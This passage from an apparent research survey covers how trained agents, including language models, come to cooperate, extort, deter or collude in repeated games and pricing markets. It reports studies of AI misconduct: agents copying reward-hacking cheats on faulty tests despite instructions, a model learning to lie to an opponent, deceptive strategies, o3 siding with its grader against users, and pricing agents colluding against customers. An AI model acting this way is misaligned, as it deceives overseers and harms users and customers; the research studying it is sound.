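| Last round | Agent's advantage in that round | Credit for cooperating now | Credit for defecting now |
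|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.75 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Agent cooperated, other defected | −2.25 | −3.94 | 3.94 |
| Agent defected, other cooperated | 2.75 | 3.15 | −3.15 |
| Both defected | −1.25 | −2.52 | 2.52 |

The update makes cooperation more likely after the other agent cooperated and less likely after it defected, which is tit-for-tat. Under ordinary training, neither agent gained by being first to reciprocate. The extra term removes this obstacle, but it is zero in the first round, when there is no history. An agent learns to open with cooperation only once its partner has begun to reciprocate.

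Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's added term can also be written as products of the two agents' advantages, under a condition on how the policies depend on their weights. They also proved that Advantage Alignment leaves Nash equilibria unchanged. Always defecting is an equilibrium, so the method does not move two agents that have already settled there. Advantage Alignment makes reciprocity easier to reach from a mixed start but cannot guarantee it.

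Duque and colleagues also trained agents for Commons Harvest, where seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. They tested five copies of their agent alongside two that harvested greedily. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a well-trained exploiter scores 1, their agent averaged 1.63 and the best alternative 0.94. This result came from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

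*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, which has an extra term for each of the others. Every term contains the same sum of past advantages, whoever caused the good or bad results. An agent that one neighbour has harmed therefore gets credit for hurting all of them. Its policy might still learn to tell them apart, but the formula does not directly reward it for retaliating only against the neighbour that harmed it.

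### Advantage Alignment in language models

Piche and colleagues applied the method to the Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The trained agents averaged 2.96 points per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 1.0 after ordinary training. Training took about as long as the ordinary method, so it avoided LOLA's heavy computation. The agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperated. Against an agent that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected.

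The results were less clear-cut in the two splitting games. The table gives average points per round over eight training runs, with the Advantage Alignment agent's score first.

| Opponent | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Another Advantage Alignment agent | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Unconditional cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

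Two greedy agents get 82.5 each in Split No-Comm and 27.5 each in Trust-and-Split. Advantage Alignment agents did much better than this when paired with each other, and they lost little to greedy opponents. In Split No-Comm, an unconditional cooperator gets only 68.3 against a greedy agent, which gets 141.7. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

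As a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze their Advantage Alignment agents and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new agents against them in Trust-and-Split. The new agents learned to cooperate, whereas the same training procedure had produced an agent that lied when the frozen opponent was GPT-OSS-120B. The new agents cooperated because their opponent's retaliation kept greed from increasing their reward.

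Piche and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to find out what produced these results. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Training method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No older versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison of games with the same random events | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
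| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the extra term was necessary in all three games, which is good evidence that the learning rule matters. But it was not always sufficient. In Split No-Comm, the agents became greedy if they trained only against the latest version of themselves. In Trust-and-Split, they hardly learned without a fair comparison between games, because luck with the hands obscured the effect of their choices.

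The strength of the term, β, also has to be chosen carefully. Training was more likely to end in greed if β was too small, but if it was too large, agents could earn credit by doing badly themselves, because a poor record multiplied by harm to the other agent gives a positive number. Agents then earn credit for retaliation itself, which could plausibly lead to a feud.

Even with tuned settings, two of the eight runs ended at the greedy level in each of the splitting games, and one run was unstable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Piche and colleagues attribute the poor runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities with which the model generated its text and those used in training. The model's language then drifted, and it often failed to follow the required format. When they tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced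 malformed output. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so this may be a fixable engineering problem, but so far the success is limited to one model family.

Training also requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore information about its rewards, though the finished agent needs neither. A developer who trains a model against copies of itself has this information, but two rival companies whose agents learn from each other in a market probably would not share it.

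### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) removed the need for this access in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their learning-aware agent plays a long series of games against a naive learner, which updates its policy after each batch. The agent keeps the whole series in memory and learns to maximise its total reward over it. It can therefore learn from experience how its behaviour in one game affects the other agent's behaviour in later ones, without seeing that agent's weights or rewards.

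In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the learning-aware agents discovered extortion. They forced naive learners into unfair cooperation, even if they themselves started out always defecting. Agents with neural networks refined the tactic over a series of games, coaxing the naive learner into cooperating early on and exploiting it towards the end.

Two agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other. Against an extortioner, always cooperating scores higher than extorting back, so each agent's extortion gave the other a reason to cooperate more. But Meulemans and colleagues found that groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other if they had not first learned to extort. These agents could not watch a partner learn between games, so they had no way to discover that reciprocity would change its behaviour.

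The same idea explains why looking further ahead can make LOLA agents less cooperative. A LOLA agent predicts how the other agent would change after one or more naive learning steps. With few steps, the predicted opponent stays close to the real one, which is also shaping its partner's learning, and the agents cooperate. With many steps, LOLA treats its opponent as a naive learner that is easy to shape, and learns to extort it. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new naive learner against a LOLA agent that had looked 20 steps ahead. The LOLA agent extorted the new learner. Two such LOLA agents earned little from each other because both used extortionate strategies, and giving the ordinary gradient more weight in their updates improved the result.

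In CleanUp-lite, another of their games, two players pick apples that grow faster when the nearby river is clean, and either can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Learning-aware agents that had trained with both naive learners and one another zapped less as training went on, and they divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with earlier methods. But in Gathering, ordinary learners usually fired more often as they trained. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but this is some evidence that learning awareness can reduce attacks as well as defection.

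### Is shaping coercion?

Extortion, like tit-for-tat, makes cooperation the other player's best reply, so an agent that has learned to shape others may use that ability unfairly. Dharna and colleagues describe another shaping method, M-FOS, whose agents rediscovered extortion without prior knowledge of it.

The language models of Piche and colleagues offer a partial test of whether restraint comes from deterrence or a preference for fairness, because some of their games were against unconditional cooperators, which never punish exploitation. In Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 44.9 points against cooperators, who averaged 37.1. The two greedy runs could account for this gap. If they did as well against cooperators as ordinary greedy agents, which won by 50.6 points to 17.5, the other six runs must have averaged about 43 points to the cooperators' 44. In Split No-Comm,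 however, the same calculation leaves the other six ahead by about 131 to 114, so at least some agents that cooperated with their own kind still exploited unconditional cooperators. Their restraint in that game looks more like deterrence than a preference for fairness.

*Best Response Shaping* provides more direct evidence. Aghajohari and colleagues trained an agent against a "detective", an opponent that approximates the best reply to the agent's policy. The agent learns policies to which the best reply also benefits the agent. They also added a self-play term, which rewards the agent for doing well against a copy of itself. With both parts, agents learned tit-for-tat in a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, they scored 0.33 with copies of themselves, close to the 0.34 that two unconditional cooperators score. An opponent that searched for a best reply to them also cooperated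 fully.

Without the self-play term, the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma defected in the first round and then copied the other player. The agents learned an extortion strategy when Aghajohari and colleagues used exact gradients instead of sampled games. In the Coin Game, agents trained without self-play exploited unconditional cooperators, took most of the gains from a best-responding opponent and failed to cooperate with copies of themselves. Learning to influence a rational opponent was enough to produce a credible threat, but the agents used that threat to claim a larger share.

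In ordinary self-play, each copy gets credit only for its own moves. The self-play term in Best Response Shaping also gives credit to the copy's moves when they benefit the agent. Aghajohari and colleagues proved that, in symmetric games, this is equivalent to training both players on the sum of their rewards. The agent's fairness therefore came from a shared objective, and the retaliation that protected that fairness came from the part of the algorithm that modelled the opponent.

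## Does it matter whom the agents train against?

An agent's learning rule determines how it responds to reward, but which behaviour earns reward depends on its opponents. Developers have tried four main ways of choosing those opponents.

In the simplest form of self-play, an agent trains only against its latest copy. Training then rewards whatever scores well against the agent's current policy, so an agent that does not yet reciprocate never faces an opponent that would make reciprocity worthwhile.

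Adding past copies as opponents also rewards the agent for beating its old strategies. This helps in games like rock-paper-scissors, where an agent can otherwise cycle, beating its last version but losing to an earlier one. But these copies play only strategies the agent has already used, and Piche and colleagues' language models became greedy even with older versions among their opponents. *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* describes a related method, in which language models write strategies as programs and refine them against a "Hall of Fame". The method produced cooperative strategies that outperformed the standard reciprocal ones, but also strategies that posed as cooperative to draw the opponent in, then exploited it.

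DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its 2019 agent for the video game StarCraft II, in a league where some agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the others. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) credit the league's separate pools of opponents with making AlphaStar robust against diverse strategies and bringing it close to the level of champion players. A two-player StarCraft match is zero-sum, so AlphaStar had no reason to learn restraint. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiters would teach an agent not to cooperate unconditionally, but they would not teach it to reciprocate. Always defecting is just as safe, since no opponent can push an agent that does so below 1 point per round.

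In a mixed pool, the opponents follow different strategies and don't have to be copies or earlier versions of the learner. Training rewards an agent for identifying what kind of opponent it faces and responding well.

### Cooperation in a mixed pool

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that training against a mixed pool of opponents can lead ordinary learners to cooperate. Their agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators each gained 1 point, two defectors gained nothing, and a lone defector gained 2 while the other player lost 1. Each learner was a small neural network that could respond to the whole history of the game. It played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating,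 like the policies in Foerster and colleagues' LOLA experiment. The learner was not told which kind of opponent it had.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, neither of which contains an opponent-shaping term. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The other, a new method called Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict how the game will continue, uses the predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, and shifts the agent towards moves that do well in the simulation. With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other, in results averaged over ten runs.

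Playing against random strategies did not directly teach the agents to cooperate. Against an opponent that cooperates in a fraction c of rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 2c − 1 per round and one that always defects earns 2c. Constant cooperation therefore beats constant defection only if it raises the opponent's rate of cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. Only about 7 per cent of strategies drawn this way respond that strongly, so defecting was mostly the agents' best choice in that half of their games.

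Yet cooperation depended on those games. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so that learners met only each other, both algorithms ended in mutual defection. The change also removed some useful preparation for the predictive method, whose network normally starts by training on 200,000 games between random strategies. But A2C, which has no such preparation, also ended in defection, so the pool of opponents must matter in its own right.

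The learners also collapsed into defection when they were in the mixed pool but knew from the start whom they were playing. Each learner received either the exact probabilities of its fixed opponent or a flag that marked another learner, and this extra information made the outcome worse. Weis and colleagues used the predictive method to test separately the steps that help explain why.

They first trained an agent against the random strategies alone. It learned to identify an opponent from its moves and switch to a good reply within a single game. Its weights did not change during the game, so it adapted through its memory of earlier rounds, much as a language model adapts to the text in its prompt.

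Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent adjusted to each opponent, the new agent could steer it and learned to extort it. The new agent earned about 0.9 points per round, less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation but more than the frozen agent earned. When both agents used A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25.

Finally, they trained two such extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, as in the mutual extortion Meulemans and colleagues described, and both became cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues had needed separate naive learners, but here every agent was both naive learner and extortioner, adapting quickly within a game and slowly through training.

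This explains why labeling opponents does damage. An agent that knows its opponent from the start can choose the right reply without watching what the opponent does. It then has no reason to learn to adapt during a game, so there is no adaptation for another learner to influence.

Early in mixed-pool training, the learners tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as the game went on. They mostly defected once they identified a fixed opponent that did not play something like tit-for-tat. Their restraint looks like deterrence, since it was reserved for opponents that could punish defection.

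The result is less secure for A2C than for the predictive method. When Weis and colleagues trained two A2C extortioners against each other outside the pool, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they went back to defecting. The study also tested only small networks in one two-player game, though Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could scale to large language models, which already adapt to their prompts. Piche and colleagues' language models had this ability and still became greedy in self-play, but they met only versions of themselves, and the small networks also failed under that condition. The obvious test would be to train language models in a mixed pool.

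### Strategies evolved against a library

Random strategies rarely retaliate consistently. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, used tougher opponents from a public library of more than 170 strategies, many of them from earlier research. These opponents did not change during training. The researchers mostly trained with an evolutionary algorithm. In each of 500 generations, it scored 40 versions of a strategy by their average payoff against the library, kept the best ten and replaced the rest with altered copies and crosses.

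Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with the standard payoffs and 200 rounds per game. Trained strategies took the top 11 places. The best averaged 2.96 points per round, close to the 3 points each player gets for mutual cooperation. The top strategies never defected first, but they retaliated quickly. Tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments. The best strategy outscored its opponent in only about 48 of its 175 games, while always-defect did so in about 162 and finished outside the top 15.

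Training for individual payoff therefore produced restraint here, although it had produced greed in self-play. Harper and colleagues suggest that one reason is that several strategies in the library retaliate harshly, which may also explain why training did not lead to extortion. In Piche and colleagues' study, a model that trained against the gullible GPT-OSS-120B, rather than against opponents that retaliate, learned to lie to it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* also supports the value of training against classic strategies. Its Q-learners were rewarded for a mixture of high payoffs and an advantage over the opponent, but they still learned a reciprocal strategy, which looks back two rounds and raises the average payoff of a population that it joins.

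A strategy's success still depends on the setting. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every type.

### Cooperation with one's own kind

A strategy that scores well is not always good at keeping rivals out of a population. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) trained three strategies to take over small populations rather than to earn points. Each strategy started as half of a population of 8, 10 or 12 players, and an opponent from the library made up the other half. Copies of high scorers then replaced random players until only one type remained, as in Willis and colleagues' simulations.

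Two of the three strategies evolved a handshake in their opening moves. It works like the recognition signal of the Southampton programs, but nobody designed it. One strategy cooperates twice and then defects. After that, it cooperates only if the opponent made the same three moves. The other opens with one cooperation and two defections. Both cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against almost all other strategies.

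Two players who use the first handshake each lose only 2 points by signalling in the third round, out of the 600 they could get from 200 rounds of mutual cooperation. If 13 of 14 players use it and defect permanently against anyone who fails to return it, while the last player uses tit-for-tat, the 13 average 2.84 points per round and the outsider averages about 1. If the 13 also cooperated with the outsider, everyone would average 3, and chance alone would decide which type took over.

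This strategy took over the whole population in 99.7 per cent of simulations that started with 13 players using it and one using another strategy, averaged over all the opponents. By chance, it would have done so in 93 per cent. The strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained for payoff had no such handshake and were better at invading. A single copy of the best one took over a population of 14 about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent by chance.

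Knight and colleagues conclude that the training objective caused the handshakes. That can't be the whole explanation, because their third strategy had the same kind of objective and evolved no handshake. It cooperates with any opponent until that opponent has defected a few times. The reason may be that its training included a 1 per cent chance of error on each move, and errors can garble a signal, but with only three trained strategies this is a guess. Adami and Hintze expected real rivals to learn to fake the handshake, but the opponents in this training were fixed and could not learn.

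An agent's restraint towards copies of itself is therefore weak evidence that it will show restraint towards others. In a test against only its own copies, the first handshake strategy would cooperate in 199 of 200 rounds.

### Competition between groups

Instructions can also divide agents into insiders and outsiders. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested a theory that repeated meetings and rivalry between groups sustain human cooperation together but not separately. In each tournament, six copies of one small language model played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and their weights did not change. In the first condition, all six played each other and each tried to maximise its own score. In the second, the agents were split into two teams of three, played only members of the other team, and aimed for the higher team score. In the third,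 they played both teammates and rivals, and aimed for high personal and team scores. The table shows how often the models cooperated over five tournaments per condition.

| Model | Repeated play only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Group competition alone did not make Qwen3 more cooperative, and it made Phi-4 less cooperative. Both cooperated more when group competition was combined with repeated play, mostly because they cooperated with their teammates. Cogito was most cooperative under group competition alone, but it did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so its choices may not have been strategic.

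Much of the increase may follow from the instructions. Mutual cooperation earns two teammates the highest joint score, so a model that tries to raise the team score should cooperate with teammates whether or not there is a rival team. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, training on the sum of both agents' rewards had a similar effect. Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more on the first move, before they knew the opponent's team. The instructions could also explain this, because two of each player's five opponents were teammates in that condition and none were under group competition alone. A condition with a team score but no rival team would have separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of rivalry.

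### Arms races in skill

When both sides keep learning, each improvement by one puts pressure on the other to improve. This arms race increases skill, but not necessarily the capacity for harm. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compare it to the evolution of cheetahs and their prey, in which each becomes faster in response to the other. Agents that improve together also face opponents at about their own level. A beginner that trained against a grandmaster would never win, so it would get no reward to learn from.

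In two-player zero-sum games, such races tend to stop producing new strategies. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that as agents become more skilled, the strategies still worth playing shrink to a small set in which each beats some of the others and loses to the rest. They expect richer developments outside zero-sum games, but these need not be peaceful. Reciprocity makes it profitable to cheat without getting caught, which favours agents that are good at detecting cheats, and then cheats that are good at avoiding detection.

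This race could strengthen or weaken deterrence. An agent that recognises exploitation sooner can retaliate sooner, which makes exploitation less attractive. Better deception delays retaliation and makes exploitation more attractive. The Hall of Fame experiments produced both robust cooperation and elaborate deception from the same procedure, so pressure from skilled opponents does not seem to determine which one results.

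### Cheating by example

Agents can also affect each other without competing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language models programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid told the models to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to pass the test. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

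Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions had no labels, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because agents take acceptance as permission and because the record shows them a method that works. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second.

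Agents did not always keep cheating. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Behaviour also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

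Competition may make agents more tempted to copy each other's cheating. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and shared successful solutions in a common library. One agent found a way to exploit the scoring system, and the trick spread through the library. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others challenged the cheating without human prompting.

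These agents cheated on their tasks but did not attack each other, and their weights did not change, so the experiments do not show that training together produces escalation. They do show that a mixed group can spread bad habits as well as curb them. Vaid notes that it is an open question whether the cheating would become permanent if developers trained later models on such records.

### General strategies and reward-seeking

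Varied training may also affect why an agent holds back. Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A reward-hacking model, like the cheating programmers, takes actions that score well but that its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts on it, so it may behave exactly as intended if it expects to be caught doing otherwise.

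Training can strengthen a trait that nobody chose to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy policy whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. Another trait became more common when it accompanied good actions and less common when it accompanied poor ones. Training could not change the trait if no available action displayed it.

The variety of training environments affects which traits correlate with reward. If a developer spreads a fixed amount of training over 100 environments, a habit that helps in only one gets about a hundredth as much practice as a strategy that works in all of them. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* found that enough diversity could make reward-seeking dominant even if it started out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic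 and Redwood Research, predicts that for the same computing budget, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

The prediction is about varied tasks, but it plausibly extends to varied opponents. In a mixed pool, always cooperating works well against few opponents, and always defecting fails against those that retaliate. An agent can do well against all of them by identifying each opponent and choosing the response that scores best against it, which is roughly what Weis and colleagues' agents learned to do. Training against varied opponents could therefore make agents cooperate more with each other, but also make that cooperation depend more on the threat of retaliation.

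The evidence on reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the longer OpenAI's o3 was trained with reinforcement learning, the more it sided with its grader against its users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Neither model was training against other agents, so an experiment that varied the opponents and then removed the threat of retaliation would be more informative about restraint.

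## Do trained agents deter others, or are they only deterred?

Two agents that never attack each other may be deterring each other, following a habit that would continue even if attacking were safe, or they may never have discovered that attacking pays. An observer who sees only peace cannot tell these cases apart, because they differ in how the agents would respond to an attack, and no attack occurs. Deterrence also requires one agent that would retaliate and another that holds back for that reason, and an agent that has learned to avoid retaliation has not necessarily learned to retaliate.

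Researchers have measured whether trained agents deter each other most closely in price-setting. Two firms that sell similar products earn more if both keep prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. A cartel is mutual restraint maintained by the threat of a price war. Successful deterrence here benefits the agents at their customers' expense.

Much of the research uses a simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Each unit costs a firm 1 to make. Two firms that each maximise their current profit charge 1.47, the competitive price, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. The table gives the profits per 100 potential customers, with firm A's first.

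| | B charges 1.93 | B charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.93** | 33.8, 33.8 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **A charges 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

If firms could choose only these two prices, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. At the competitive price, 94 of the 100 customers buy something, compared with 73 at the monopoly price, which is 31 per cent higher. Firms can also choose other prices, so they can escalate by answering a price cut with a deeper one.

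### High prices among Q-learners

Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in this market, with 1,000 simulated markets per experiment. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered what both firms had charged in the previous period, so it kept 3,375 scores, one for each price it could choose after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The programs chose at random at first and explored less and less. They could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance. Over a wide range of settings, they ended up earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would bring.

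Two checks suggested that retaliation played a part. Programs without memory, which could not retaliate, earned little extra profit. So did programs that gave little weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.35, the extra profit was only 16 per cent of a cartel's, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for most of that.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and then both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, the second program dropped to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut left the first program worse off. No program learned grim trigger, under which a single random experiment would have started a lasting price war.

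### Are the price wars punishment?

Critics reply that high prices can also come from a quirk of the algorithm. Q-learning updates only the score of the price that a program has just charged. Suppose a program tries a low price while its rival is charging even less. The poor result lowers the score for that price, and the program may not try it again, even after the rival has raised its price and undercutting would be profitable. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulations in which John Asker and colleagues traced high prices to this feature. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists the feature and too little exploration among the conditions under which programs without memory keep prices high. According to research cited in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Q-learners stop keeping prices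 high when they explore enough.

Calvano and colleagues answered in 2023 by distinguishing "genuine" from "spurious" collusion, a distinction that *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains. Collusion is genuine if rewards and punishments keep prices high, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable way to undercut each other. Calvano and colleagues classed their own programs' collusion as genuine because the programs retaliated and because prices depended on how much weight the programs gave to future profits. Their 2020 experiments also support this view. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which would be unlikely if prices were only drifting back to their usual level.

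Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) make the most thorough challenge in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, froze them and reproduced the original result. When they forced one program to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of them. But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price also fell, in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same resting point or cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance, whether or not it was an attack.

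Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that a real punishment rule may respond to any departure from the usual prices. Their stronger evidence is that the best possible plan against each partner's frozen strategy, which need not be a one-period price cut followed by a return to normal, raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. In five pairs that they trained until their strategies had stabilised, as in the original study, the gain was still 10.4 per cent. The programs never found these plans because they had stopped exploring.

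The programs also responded badly to threats from opponents they had not trained with. When they faced a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating, 77 per cent undercut it within four periods and set off a permanent price war. When programs from different pairs met, their markup over the competitive price fell by 80 per cent.

The retaliation therefore made a simple attack unprofitable, but it did not produce deterrence stability. One side could still gain by attacking first, so the peace would last only until someone looked for a better attack. This may be a weakness of the simplest Q-learners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned high prices at which each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's, and learned them much faster.

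### A forced cut in a copied market

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, applied the forced-cut test to language models. They copied a running market, including the agents' histories and notes. In the copy, they forced one agent to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, then let both markets continue. The two markets used the same random draws, so apart from small technical variations, any later difference came from the cut.

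Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the forced firm drops to 1.63. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the full cut and its response is 1. If the rival charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0.

A firm that lowers its price after a competitor's cut is not necessarily retaliating. A firm that cares only about its current profit would also lower its price, by about 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut in this market. Tran and Yu therefore counted a trained pair as enforcing a cartel only if the pair kept prices high, one agent responded to the other's cut more strongly than such a firm would, and the cut lost money over nine periods.

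As a control, Tran and Yu ran the test on agents known to punish, to check that it could detect punishment. Q-learners responded with 1.30, and a language model instructed to punish cuts responded with 1.72. In both cases, the forced cut lost money. They also tested agents whose training or instructions counted only the current period, which had no reason to punish. Finally, they multiplied all costs and prices by ten. This doesn't change the strategic situation, so an agent that has worked out its market should charge ten times as much, while one that follows a fixed rule about numbers might not.

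### What each opponent taught

Most of the trained agents came from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Before training, it charged so much that it earned only 13 per cent of the competitive profit, and it did not respond to its rival. Tran and Yu trained it against different opponents using GRPO, the kind of policy-gradient method that made Piche and colleagues' models greedy.

In self-play, the model learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, just above the competitive markup of 0.47. It did not respond to a forced cut in its rival's price. When prices were scaled up tenfold, it still added only 0.50, although the competitive markup had risen to 4.73. Two copies never undercut each other systematically, so training gave the model no incentive to respond to its rival's price.

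A fixed rule can earn cartel-level profits. In a second game, two traders privately learn what an asset is worth. The more they buy or sell, the more the price moves against them, so both earn more if both trade less. After self-play, Qwen3-0.6B ordered a quantity equal to the asset value it was shown. In one version of the market, this happened to earn about as much as a cartel would. But neither copy responded when the other traded more aggressively, and a model trained to care only about the current period learned the same rule.

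The model learned to keep its price at the monopoly level when trained against tit-for-tat, which here copied the model's last price. A version trained only for current profit undercut the opponent until prices were nearly competitive, so the prospect of retaliation must have restrained the first version. When Tran and Yu paired the model with a copy of itself, both charged 2.00 and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Yet neither responded when the other was forced to cut its price, and the cut gained the firm that made it 0.39 of a period's competitive profit. This happened in all three training runs. The model had learned to avoid provoking retaliation, but it had not learned to retaliate because tit-for-tat never cut its price first. Two other small models trained this way did not keep their prices high when paired with copies of themselves.

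The third opponent was a cheater. It normally charged the monopoly price, but from the third period on it cut its price by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. It stopped cheating, for ten periods, only if the model started a price war by charging at least 0.1 less than both the cheater's reduced price and the competitive price. Each war cost the model 27 per cent of a period's competitive profit, but over a 16-period game, answering every price cut with a war earned 5 per cent more than matching the cut.

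The model did not learn the price war in any of the nine runs. Instead, it learned tit-for-tat, matching the cheater's last price. This was immediately profitable but did nothing to stop the cheating. When two copies of the trained model played each other, however, the same strategy could work as a deterrent. In seven of the nine runs, both copies kept their prices high, and when one was forced to cut its price, the other matched the full cut. The cut lost money in four of these seven runs. It was profitable in the other three because the copies mostly took turns charging the lower price, so the one that cut first was cheaper in every other period.

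In the remaining two runs, prices collapsed. One pair answered low prices with still lower ones until both firms were selling below cost. In the other pair, a copy occasionally cut its price to cost without provocation, and both often stayed there. The same training could lead to either restraint or escalation. With only nine runs, the 95 per cent interval for the share that enforced a cartel is 14 to 79 per cent.

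The four enforcing pairs and those trained against tit-for-tat both normally charge about 2.00 and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so normal prices and profits cannot be used to tell them apart. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, the forced price cuts showed which one retaliated.

Even the enforcing pairs deterred only large attacks. At a price of 2.00, a 10 per cent cut gains a firm 0.395 of a period's competitive profit, and its rival's matching cut costs it 0.434 in the next period. If the firms keep passing the cut back and forth, it loses money only if

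d × 0.434 > 0.395,

which requires a discount factor d above 0.91. Smaller cuts were generally profitable even when the rival matched them, while cuts of 20 per cent lost money. Further self-play weakened the deterrent. After 50 more rounds of training against itself, one enforcing model let the echo of a cut fade sooner, and a 10 per cent cut became profitable.

### Why the models missed the price war

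The models failed to learn to answer a cheat with a war because they rarely tried it, not because its benefits came too late. In each run, the model tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. Early in a game, answering with a war instead of a match would have earned the model about one extra period's worth of competitive profit, and the algorithm would have reinforced the war if the model had tried it often enough.

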